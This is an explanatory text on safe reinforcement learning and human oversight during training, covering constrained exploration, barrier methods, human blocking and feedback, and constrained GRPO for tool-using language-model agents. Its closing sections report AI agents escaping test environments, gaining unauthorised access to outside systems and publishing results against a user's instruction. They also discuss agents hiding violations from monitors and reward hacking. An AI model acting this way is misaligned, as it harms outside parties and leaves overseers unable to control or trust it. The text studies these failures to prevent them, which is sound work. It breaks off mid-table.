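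The model's accuracy was also a poor guide to safety. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model trained on the resulting data predicted more accurately but made a worse filter. Dalal and colleagues conclude that varied data matters more than accurate predictions.

### Expanding a set of safe states

An agent can also start from a few places that are known to be safe and work outwards. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give every state an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold *h*. They assume that this value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every state, supplies a cautious lower bound *l*. If s′ is already in the safe set, the agent can also classify s as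 meeting the threshold when

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

For example, the hospital robot might need a corridor at least 80 centimetres wide, in a building where the width changes by at most 10 centimetres per metre. It measures a width of 110 centimetres, with an error of up to 5, so the lower bound is 105 and the next 2.5 metres are certain to be wide enough. After driving 2 metres, it measures 100 centimetres, so the next 1.5 metres from there are also safe.

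Before entering a new state, the agent also checks that it can get there and back through safe states. It chooses to visit the state whose safety value is most uncertain among the safe states that might help extend the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everywhere it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

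They tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave once inside. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that avoided steep slopes without planning a way back soon got stuck, and a version that ignored the slopes attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge. The full algorithm worked safely in this test, but it used narrower confidence bounds than the theorem requires and settings tuned to the terrain.

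The guarantee fails if the safety value changes abruptly, because it assumes gradual change. If a door frame narrowed the corridor from 100 centimetres to 70, the robot would classify the doorway as safe from a metre away and drive into the frame.

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the agent knows where each action will take it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the agent learn this too, and count it as safe if it can always recover. Suppose the hospital robot carries a tall load that sways, and the goal is for the load to stand still and upright. A Lyapunov function *v* gives each state a number that is zero only at the goal. For physical systems, the energy is often a good choice of *v*. If a policy reduces *v* at every step from everywhere in the region where v(x) ≤ c, the load never leaves that region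 and eventually settles.

The robot isn't certain how the load will respond, so the algorithm requires that

upper bound on v(next state) < v(x) − margin

where the margin allows for checking only a grid of points and not every possible state. The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest region that passes, collects data inside it, updates the model and repeats. The robot might begin with gentle turns and gradually learn which faster ones it can handle.

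The proof requires smooth dynamics, a suitable Lyapunov function, a starting policy that is safe near the goal, and a model whose stated uncertainty covers the true dynamics. In a simulation that satisfied these conditions, an agent improved its control of an upright pendulum without letting it fall. But if the engineers fitted the robot's model to light loads and then gave the robot a heavy one, the model's predictions could be wrong by more than its stated uncertainty, and the algorithm could allow a turn that tips the load over.

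### Staying inside a limit with a barrier

A log-barrier method changes the training objective so that reward becomes harder to pursue as the policy approaches its limit. With expected cost C(π) and limit *d*, the objective is

maximise J(π) + η log(d − C(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin d − C(π) shrinks to zero, and the small positive number η controls how large the margin is when the logarithm starts to have an effect. In effect, the method penalises cost with a weight of η / (d − C(π)).

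With η = 0.1 and a limit of 0.03 collisions per trip, a robot that always takes the middle route has a margin of 0.01, so the penalty is 10 points per collision. The short route is still better after this penalty, so training shifts some trips to it. When the short route's share reaches 7.5%, the margin is 0.004 and the penalty is 25, which makes the two routes equally good. The robot settles there, with 0.026 collisions per trip and a task reward of 6.15, compared with 6.25 for the best policy within the limit. A smaller η would bring the reward closer to 6.25. The multiplier methods described earlier raise the penalty only after the policy has exceeded the limit, whereas a barrier raises it before the policy reaches the limit.

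The update must still be small enough to keep the robot within the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) identifies choosing the step size as the main difficulty. If one update made the robot take the short route on another 6% of trips, the robot would average 0.031 collisions a trip.

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that getting close to the limit also requires more precise measurements, because the method divides by an estimated margin to set the penalty. On the middle route, the robot would need about 800 trips to estimate its margin with a standard error half the margin's size. At the policy where it settles, it would need about 6,300 trips and would have about 160 collisions during them, without exceeding the limit.

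Chen and colleagues apply the barrier to human feedback, estimating the margin from people's judgements of whether individual trajectories are safe. They use a cautious estimate of the margin and choose a step size that keeps the policy within the limit despite the likely errors. Their guarantee also covers the slightly altered policies that the agent runs to work out which way to change. But halving the error in the final policy multiplies the leading terms of the bounds on required data by 64 for trajectories and 256 for human judgements.

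The method also has to start within the limit. A robot that picks routes at random has 0.04 collisions a trip, so its margin is negative and the logarithm is undefined. Constrained policy optimisation can recover from such a start, but a barrier method cannot calculate its objective there. A robot that imitates the porters who take the long route on 90% of trips starts at 0.006 collisions a trip, well within the limit.

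### A test with sampled models in 2026

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans with several plausible models of its environment and keeps its cost within the limit in all of them. Suppose five models put the middle route's collision rate at 0.01, 0.02, 0.025, 0.03 and 0.06. A robot that relied on the average, 0.029, would always take the middle route, and if the true rate were 0.06, it would average twice the permitted number of collisions. A robot that satisfies the limit in every model can take the middle route on half its trips and the long route on the rest. If its first trips show that 0.06 is too pessimistic, it can use the middle route more often.

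Among the policies that are safe in every model, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted reward, provided it will produce enough new information. The researchers prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the limit. The proof requires a known bound on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe for every environment within that bound.

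They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with 30 sampled models and five runs of each version. In one task, the agent swings a pendulum upright under a limit on its speed. In the other, it swings up a pole attached to a cart, with a limit on how far the cart moves. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | How the method samples its models | Final return | Largest violation, averaged over runs |
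|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keeps the same models throughout | −190.3 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Draws new models each episode | −195.6 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Draws a new prediction at each step | −185.5 | 0 |
| Pole on a cart | Keeps the same models throughout | −274.8 | 0 |
| Pole on a cart | Draws new models each episode | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Pole on a cart | Draws a new prediction at each step | −274.8 | 0 |

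The only violations were small compared with the cart task's limit of 1.5. When the researchers enforced the limit only for the average model, the agent broke it in both tasks. The theorem can require a very large number of models, but the researchers report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their main experiments also used step-by-step sampling, which the theorem does not cover. The results are therefore better evidence for the practical method than for the theory.

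Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive round a stack of tyres. They first collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second. The car then learned over 75 episodes, in three runs. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. The car earned more reward than under its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout, whereas a version that relied on average cost predictions had higher costs. This is better evidence for a delivery robot than another simulated pendulum would be, but the tyres were stationary, unlike pedestrians, and the safety theorem does not cover the five neural networks the car used.

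### What the agent still has to be told

All of these methods restrict how the agent pursues an objective somebody else has supplied. A collision shield, an action filter or a barrier would still let the robot drop its parcel outside the pharmacy door if that earned points. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm has no task reward, so it could identify where the robot can drive safely but not which ward needs the medicine. Somebody also has to define harm, and any errors in a reward or cost learned from the nurses would carry over to the trained robot.

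Practising in a simulator can give the robot a reasonable first policy, but the real hospital will differ from the simulated one. Vignola and colleagues treat a simulator as one possible source of the initial model, with an explicit bound on its error. If the simulator predicts 0.01 collisions per trip on the middle route, and engineers are sure it underestimates the true rate by at most 0.03, the true rate is at most 0.04. The robot can safely take that route on three quarters of its trips and the long route on the rest.

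But the engineers can't verify the simulator's error bound by running the simulator. If it leaves out visiting hours, when the true rate is 0.08, the same policy averages 0.06 collisions, twice the limit. The engineers need real measurements to discover this, preferably from trips porters have already made. Isolated test environments for software agents have a similar weakness if they differ from the systems the agents will later use.

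### Whether caution hides better behaviour

A common objection is that an agent may never discover the best behaviour if it never takes risks. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, observes that many safety methods always block the same action in a given state. The agent then never learns what the action is worth and may settle for a worse policy. If the hospital's shield blocks every route on which a collision is possible, the robot always takes the long route, which has a true value of 3 instead of 4.8, and it loses 1.8 points on every trip however long it trains.

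Chen addresses this by making some restrictions depend on how the agent reached its current state. For example, a robot that must not move right twice in a row can still try moving right from every square, as long as it sometimes reaches the square from another direction. Chen gives a condition for checking in advance whether such a rule preserves the best policy, but the check requires a known, deterministic environment. The approach suits rules about sequences of actions but doesn't help with hazards such as a staircase, which is dangerous whichever way the robot approaches it.

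Methods that expand the safe set offer a more general solution because their initial restrictions are temporary. Each safe measurement can make new places or policies available, and the theorems of Turchetta and colleagues and of Vignola and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, exploration eventually covers everything the agent can safely reach. Caution can also speed up learning. The shielded car and the filtered spaceship both learned faster because they spent less time recovering from crashes.

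But "safely reachable" excludes some good behaviour. Vignola and colleagues compare their final policy only with policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. If a much better policy lies beyond a set of unsafe ones, the agent isn't guaranteed to find it. In the hospital, a quick, empty corridor might lie on the far side of the crowded waiting area, but a robot that must always be safe can't cross to look for it. A porter could carry the robot across and let it explore from there, if somebody already knows that the other side is a safe place to start.

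## Avoiding harm during training with human overseers

A nurse can see that a robot is about to hit somebody even if no engineer has written a formula for the danger. But in standard RLHF, she gives feedback only after the robot's trip is over. If the reward model needs 20 recorded collisions to learn that collisions are bad, the robot must first have 20 collisions. Frye and Feige (2019) also point out in *PARENTING* that inferring a reward does not by itself stop the agent from exploring dangerously.

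An agent that happens to avoid a danger during training may not learn to avoid it later. In a test from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it always started far from the trap and rarely went near it, so the overseer had no chance to label the trap as unsafe. When agents trained this way later started close to the trap, 75% of them failed.

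Harm during training is easier to avoid with a language model that only answers questions, because a paid judge can read a harmful answer before any user sees it. A delivery robot can do harm during the trip itself. To prevent this, people have to judge an action before the robot takes it, judge an imagined version of the trip, or supply enough judgements to keep every policy within a limit on harm.

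### Blocking dangerous actions

The most direct approach is for a person to watch the agent and stop it from causing harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. The person blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, and the program substituted a safe action. A classifier learned from these decisions which actions the person would block. After about four hours, the classifier took over the blocking, and the agent continued training without a person.

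In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise, this prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. An agent that was only penalised for catastrophes kept causing them, because it forgot the penalties once it stopped seeing examples of catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the classifier reduced catastrophes but didn't eliminate them. The agent found situations in which the classifier made mistakes, much as a policy in RLHF finds errors in its reward model.

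Saunders and colleagues concluded that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour. The classifier needs examples of danger, and someone has to watch all the safe behaviour between them. Suppose the hospital's classifier needs 1,000 examples of the robot about to collide. On the middle route, where this happens once every fifty trips, a porter would have to watch 50,000 four-minute trips, or about 3,300 hours. A porter who caught 99% of the dangerous moments would still allow ten collisions.

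Human overseers also need time to react. The shield in the earlier example made the robot brake when someone walking towards it was 2 metres away. A porter who takes a second to react would have to notice the danger at 4.5 metres, because the robot and the person approach each other at 2.5 metres a second.

### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can judge a collision that never happened if a simulator produces the recording. Reddy and colleagues don't assume that engineers already have a simulator. Their method, called ReQueST, learns one from recorded trajectories, as a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A program then composes imaginary trajectories for the overseer to label, by solving

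maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ under the learned model, and J measures how useful labelling it would be. The program uses four versions of J, which respectively favour trajectories on which several reward models disagree, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike any already labelled. The overseer marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program refits the reward models. This cycle repeats until the overseer is satisfied.

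The search for high predicted rewards can expose reward hacking before it happens. For the delivery robot, the search would find the trip that scores 10 points by dropping the parcel outside the pharmacy. Judges could reject this trip before any real parcel fell, as long as the simulator had learned from the recordings that parcels can fall.

The number λ sets how realistic the imagined behaviour must be. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when they allowed only trajectories that were possible under the learned model. In the task with the trap, they had to set λ to zero so that the program could place the agent in the trap without first moving it there. The resulting reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. But the researchers had designed this task to favour the method by starting training and testing in opposite corners.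 The labels also came from a program with access to the true reward.

Learning the simulator can also cause harm. Reddy and colleagues collected their recordings mostly by letting an agent act at random, which may take it into unsafe states. They argue that engineers would need to take this risk only once, because the simulator can be reused for many later tasks.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the random actions and the simulated overseers with people. Their agent saw a virtual arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In another, the distance between two blocks determined the reward, so the agent could corrupt the reward by touching the blocks.

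| Stage | What people did | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 contractors explored the arena and tried to avoid its hazards | 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds | 160 hours |
| First round of feedback | One contractor judged imagined clips of random behaviour | 500 clips | 8 hours |
| Second round of feedback | One contractor judged imagined clips with very high or very low predicted reward | 200 clips | 2 hours |

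The contractors judged a clip by using the mouse to draw a curve called a reward sketch. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom when the agent came too close to the edge or a block. To choose its actions in the real arena, the finished agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 steps and then planned again.

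In the arena with the edge, training with this method caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which caused over 900 even in the best case. The agent ate about two of the three apples, compared with one for an agent that moved at random and all three for standard reinforcement learning. Every fall during training happened because a contractor made a mistake while exploring, and the researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent these mistakes. When they removed the recordings with accidents and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before, so the simulator could be trained without examples of real falls.

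In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed them apart to give itself a permanently high reward and barely collected any apples. Only the agent trained on imagined behaviour could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge.

Some parts of this process would not work in a hospital. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the "real" arena, and they acknowledge that engineers couldn't do this in the real world. They had hoped to test a finished agent inside the learned simulator, but the simulator's images became too distorted over a whole run. Planning for a 15-second run also took about 15 minutes on 50 machines.

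They also had to write part of the reward by hand, because an agent that followed the sketches would walk up to an apple and stay there. They added a bonus for any sudden drop in a high predicted reward, which normally meant the agent had eaten the apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

Exploration itself could cause many accidents in a hospital. In 160 hours, porters could steer the robot along the middle route 2,400 times, and at the usual rate they would have 48 collisions. The porters would have to drive much more carefully, or the engineers could record trips that porters already make, which would add no collisions. Rahtz and colleagues suggest the second option. They also warn that some hazards have no visible near misses for a judge to mark. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets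 go.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, greatly reduced the time people spend on feedback. They recorded 600 drives in a car-racing game and trained a world model, a learned simulator. To produce clips for feedback, a person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately going onto the grass, which counted as unsafe. In the same game, the search used in ReQueST took over three minutes to compose each clip, so the overseer of the best agent trained that way had to wait through about four hours of computation.

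The person answered 500 questions about pairs of clips, saying whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. The answers became target probabilities for the Bradley–Terry model. If only one clip was safe, the target probability of preferring it was 1, whereas the target for an ordinary preference, such as for faster driving, was 0.75. A difference in reward of 1.1 points matches a target of 0.75, whereas training towards a target of 1 keeps increasing the difference between safe and unsafe clips. When both clips were unsafe, the target was 0.5 however bad each one was, so the model couldn't learn from these pairs that some violations are worse than others.

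Giving these reasons took little extra time, 66 minutes in total compared with 62 for preferences alone. The car spent significantly less of its time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It also slowed down for bends and earned less reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues count none for their own method, but they exclude the original recordings, in which the driver sometimes deliberately took unsafe actions.

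The car still stayed on the road when the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. But its driving deteriorated sharply when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. The car also drove much worse when both the road and the grass changed colour, so a robot trained this way might need new recordings after a hospital replaced its floors.

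### Asking before acting

An agent that can tell when a situation is unfamiliar doesn't need constant supervision. In Frye and Feige's algorithm, an agent that has already asked *f* questions in its present surroundings asks another with probability pᶠ. It always asks the first time. After ten questions, it almost never asks if p = 0.5, but still asks 90% of the time if p = 0.99.

When the agent asks the overseer for guidance, it proposes two actions. The overseer picks one, accepts either, or rejects both, in which case the agent proposes another pair. The agent trains its policy directly on the overseer's answers without inferring a reward, so it doesn't experiment with forbidden actions to see whether they earn reward. It can also record clips of its behaviour for the overseer to compare later, as in RLHF.

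Frye and Feige tested this in a small gridworld where the agent died if it fell into the water. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best policy.

| Training method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Asking with p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
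| Asking with p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agents needed about as much feedback as the agents that learned only from comparisons, but they died far less often because they got it before acting. The conditions were very favourable, though, because a program that knew a safe policy gave perfect answers and the world was small enough for the agent to count how often it had asked about each kind of surroundings. A robot in a hospital corridor would never see exactly the same scene twice, so it would need a way to measure how similar two scenes are. If that measure treated a running child as equivalent to a walking adult, the robot might not ask about the child.

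An agent that follows its overseer's advice could also end up no better than the overseer. Frye and Feige address this by showing the overseer progressively longer clips, so that the benefits of an unfamiliar action become visible. In a game about watering plants, the overseer's own policy watered about two plants per run. An agent that learned from clips of up to four steps did nearly as well as standard reinforcement learning, which watered more than five. This took 1,000 questions at each clip length.

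Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies what an agent can guarantee by asking for help when it gets only one run, in an environment that may contain traps from which it can't recover. The agent knows the environment is one of a finite number of possibilities, each with finitely many states and actions. At each step it either acts or lets an advisor act for it. It gradually rules out possible environments, and delegates when an action might lead to a trap in any that remain.

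Kosoy proved that the agent's average loss, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, approaches zero as it plans over longer and longer periods. The theorem assumes that the advisor avoids traps and has some minimum chance of taking the best action. Without that minimum chance, the robot might never learn enough. If porters always avoid a certain corridor, the robot can't tell whether the corridor leads to an open staircase or the porters dislike it.

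*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) measures success by the probability of never having a catastrophe. This probability is the product of the chances of getting through each round safely, so small risks build up. A robot with a 99.9% chance of completing each trip safely has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a catastrophe.

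They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The agent can do better if it can apply what it learns to similar situations, and if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for a standard online learning algorithm to learn. The share of rounds in which it asks then approaches zero over time, as does its shortfall compared with the mentor. The agent still takes the mentor as its standard of safety, so a porter who didn't know about a newly polished floor could not warn the robot about it.

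### Keeping every policy within the limit

Chen and colleagues use people's judgements of completed trajectories, together with the log barrier described earlier, to keep every policy that runs during RLHF within its limit. Nobody has to block actions or answer questions during a trajectory.

Each update begins with the current policy making a batch of trips. Several evaluators judge whether each trip was acceptable, and the algorithm converts the share who said yes into a score, using an assumed formula for how people choose. It then averages the scores to estimate the policy's margin and subtracts an allowance for error.

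If the delivery robot's estimated margin is 0.010 collisions a trip and the allowance for error is 0.004, the algorithm uses a margin of 0.006. With the same barrier setting as before (η = 0.1), the penalty on a collision rises from 10 points to about 17, so the allowance makes the robot more cautious.

To find out how to improve the policy, the algorithm runs slightly altered versions of it, and evaluators compare the resulting trips with the originals. Both trips in a pair use the same random numbers, so they are identical until the two policies choose different actions, which removes much of the noise. Each pair also uses a different random alteration, whereas earlier methods used the same one for every pair in an update. The earlier methods' estimates were correct on average over many updates, but any single estimate could be badly wrong, and one bad update is enough to break the limit.

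The algorithm then chooses a step small enough to use at most half of the cautious margin. With a margin of 0.006, the robot's collision rate may rise by at most 0.003, so the update can move fewer than 4% of trips from the middle route to the short one. As the margin shrinks, the steps become smaller.

The proof that every policy stays within its limits with high probability requires a safe starting policy, a correct formula for people's choices, and a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters. It also assumes that whenever a policy is close to several limits, some small change would move it away from all of them at once.

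The number of judgements needed is very large. For a policy with *d* adjustable parameters and a final error of about ε, the requirements grow in proportion to

trajectories: ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵

human judgements: ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

if we ignore constants and slowly growing factors. The first term for judgements comes from estimating the margin over about ε⁻² updates, with ε⁻⁴ trajectories in each and ε⁻² evaluators for each trajectory. In the second term, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the judgements by 32.

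The language-model experiment described earlier adjusted only eight parameters, but a full run with its settings still requires about 157 million judgements. At four seconds each, these would take people about 175,000 hours.

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test with six states, three actions and three limits. A baseline that adjusts multipliers broke at least one limit in 66.6% of its policies when the feedback had little noise, and in 68.9% when it had more. The barrier method never broke a limit in ten runs at either noise level, but the baseline came closer to the best achievable reward. In the language-model experiment, the baseline's policies were more helpful, even counting only those that met the harmlessness requirement. Those averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, compared with a final score of 2.74 for the barrier method.

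A company that keeps its unfinished language models away from users might therefore prefer the multiplier method and release only a model that passes a separate safety test. The barrier method is more useful when the policy acts on real people while it learns, as it would in the hospital.

### Human time, assumptions and remaining harm

The tests used very different tasks, so the figures below can't be used to rank the methods, but they show where each method needs people and what can still go wrong.

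| Method | Human time in the tests | Main assumptions | Harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, then a classifier | About 4 hours of constant attention | The person notices every danger in time, and the classifier learns to do the same | None when dangers were simple, some when they were varied |
| Imagined behaviour, Rahtz and colleagues | 160 hours exploring and 10 hours judging | People can explore safely, and the learned simulator is accurate | The explorers' own accidents |
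| Imagined behaviour with reasons, Kazantzidis and colleagues | 5 minutes driving in the simulator and 66 minutes judging, plus 600 recorded drives | The recordings cover the hazards, and people judge unsafe clips reliably | Unsafe driving in the recordings |
| Asking first, Frye and Feige | About 49 questions, which a program answered | The agent recognises unfamiliar situations, and the mentor is right | 0.6 deaths on average |
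| Feasible policies, Chen and colleagues | About 157 million judgements, which a program supplied | A safe starting policy and a known formula for people's choices | No policy over the limit, but individual harmful responses remain possible |

When overseers have to work may matter as much as how many hours they work. Contractors can split 160 hours of exploration and finish before the agent starts to act. Blocking needs fewer hours in simple cases, but the overseer has to concentrate throughout and react immediately. Asking needs the least attention, but somebody has to be available whenever a question comes up.

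If the hospital wants to avoid even a single collision, limiting the average number of collisions won't be enough. Blocking actions and asking a human can aim to prevent each one, but both assume that the robot has a safe alternative to the action it selected. A robot that stops in a corridor to wait for a porter's answer could hold up a patient on the way to surgery.

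## Training language-model agents that act on real systems

Language models can act through software tools, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. Like the delivery robot, such an agent can cause damage while it is still learning. Suppose the hospital connects one to the pharmacy's ordering system and asks it to cancel duplicate orders.

| Term | Delivery robot | Ordering agent |
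|---|---|---|
| State | Where the robot is and what it carries | The contents of every system the agent can reach |
| Action | Taking a route | A tool call, such as cancelling an order |
| Trajectory | One trip | One attempt at the task, which may last hours |
| Cost | 1 for each collision | 1 if the attempt includes anything out of bounds, such as opening patient records |
| Irreversible step | Knocking somebody down the stairs | Cancelling a drug that a patient needs tonight |

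The agent sees only part of the state, as text, and the text may be wrong. If engineers tell it that real orders for patients' medicine are test data, everything it reads may look just as it would in a genuine test. It will then cancel the orders while following its instructions.

Engineers have to list what is out of bounds to define the cost. The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Each of these could be a separate cost with its own limit. Scoring one action at a time would miss some of the harm, so the cost has to depend on the whole attempt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.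 For example, the ordering agent might have permission to read the orders, read the list of beds and write to the supplier, but by doing all three it could tell the supplier which patient takes which drug.

An action is irreversible if nothing the agent or its overseers do later can undo its effects. OpenAI describes an example from its own offices, in which a model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. The user had told the model to post the results only in the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions instead and published them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. An algorithm that checks for a way back before every move, like that of Turchetta and colleagues, would have to treat publishing as irreversible.

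### Exploring with tools

In ordinary RLHF, a chat model explores by writing varied responses for raters or a reward model to score. If a response explains how to cancel every order in a pharmacy, no orders are cancelled, and engineers can delete the text. An agent with tools explores by taking actions, so trying the same thing on a real system could cancel the orders.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI's developers described how they trained a language-model agent. They gave a model tools, locked it "in a room", as one of them put it, and let it discover by experiment when to use each one. The company can run this training on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, so whether exploration does harm depends on how well those machines are isolated from outside systems. If one attempt in 100,000 affects an outside system,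 about ten attempts in a million will do so. Because the grader scores only the result, an agent that succeeds by exceeding its limits scores as high as one that succeeds within them.

Testing is risky for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) singles out cybersecurity tests, which favour models that persist and find ways round obstacles. Evaluators run these tests many thousands of times. Companies also reduce a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do.

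### Limits for large models

Many engineers now train large models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the program samples a group of attempts and scores each one against the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, usually with the same KL penalty as in RLHF. GRPO doesn't need a critic, the second network that other methods train to predict returns.

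*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds cost limits to this method. Each cost is 1 if an attempt breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit is the largest share of attempts that may break the rule. Each cost has its own multiplier, as in the multiplier methods described earlier, and the program rescales the multipliers so that the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1.

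The order of the steps in the calculation matters a great deal. Suppose the ordering agent makes eight attempts at a task. Success earns 10 points, going out of bounds incurs a penalty of 1, and reward and penalty each have a weight of 0.5. The engineers can combine reward and penalty into one number and then compare it across the eight attempts, or they can standardise each separately and then combine the results.

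| Attempt | How many of the eight | Combine, then standardise | Standardise, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within bounds | 3 | +1.05 | +0.69 |
| Succeeds by opening patient records | 1 | +0.84 | −0.82 |
| Fails within bounds | 4 | −1.00 | −0.31 |

Combining the reward and cost before standardising them makes the agent more likely to open patient records, even with equal weights, because a difference of 10 points far outweighs a cost of 1. The weight on the cost would have to exceed 0.85 before training discouraged the violation. Girgis and colleagues prove that, with this order, changing one multiplier also alters the effective weight of the reward and of every other cost, so they standardise first. Neither order helps when no attempt in a group breaks the rule, since the cost then carries no information. With a violation rate of 1% and groups of eight, that happens in about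 92% of groups.

Girgis and colleagues first tested the method in a gridworld with lava and a battery that ran down, allowing a 1% violation rate for each. Standardising before combining made training steadier, and violations rose towards the limit. Combining before standardising drove violations almost to zero, which they count as a fault because the multipliers no longer controlled the outcome. Too few violations might be acceptable in a hospital, but in their driving experiment combining first led to too many.

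That experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path from images, with a reward for progress, comfort and similar goals. Three limits required the car to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay within the drivable area and drive in the correct direction in 99% of scenes. (Girgis and colleagues also cite *SafeVLA*, a 2025 study that applied constrained learning to models that control robots.) The table gives the experiment's results on difficult test scenes from real driving.

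| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Correct direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| GRPO, a violation cancels the whole reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, standardised first | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
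| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Multiplier method with a critic | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress than the imitator but left the road more often. Adjustable multipliers reversed this. But no method met all three limits on these scenes, and constrained GRPO caused collisions in 4.3% of them, more than four times the limit. In artificial scenes that tested whether the car could recover from a bad position, it caused collisions in 14.7%, compared with 10.5% for the method with a critic. The case for constrained GRPO is therefore that it comes fairly close to the method with a critic without needing one, though it doesn't keep a model within its limits in unfamiliar conditions.

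Limits can also protect answer quality. In a test on school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set minimum rates for correctness and valid formatting. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7% of problems right, using 257 tokens on average. A GRPO method without limits shortened answers to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were correct.

A limit of 1% may be reasonable in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. For an agent connected to real systems, it would allow 10,000 violations in a million attempts. The cost signal would also be less reliable. A driving simulator contains the exact position of the road's edge, but the ordering agent's violations would have to be detected by a monitor, often another language model. If training subtracts points whenever the monitor flags a violation, the agent can improve its score by behaving well or by hiding what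 it does. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

### Unauthorised access in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system during testing by an independent company, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot during training. *OpenAI resumes frontier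 AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in response.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Until it had new safeguards and rules for testers |
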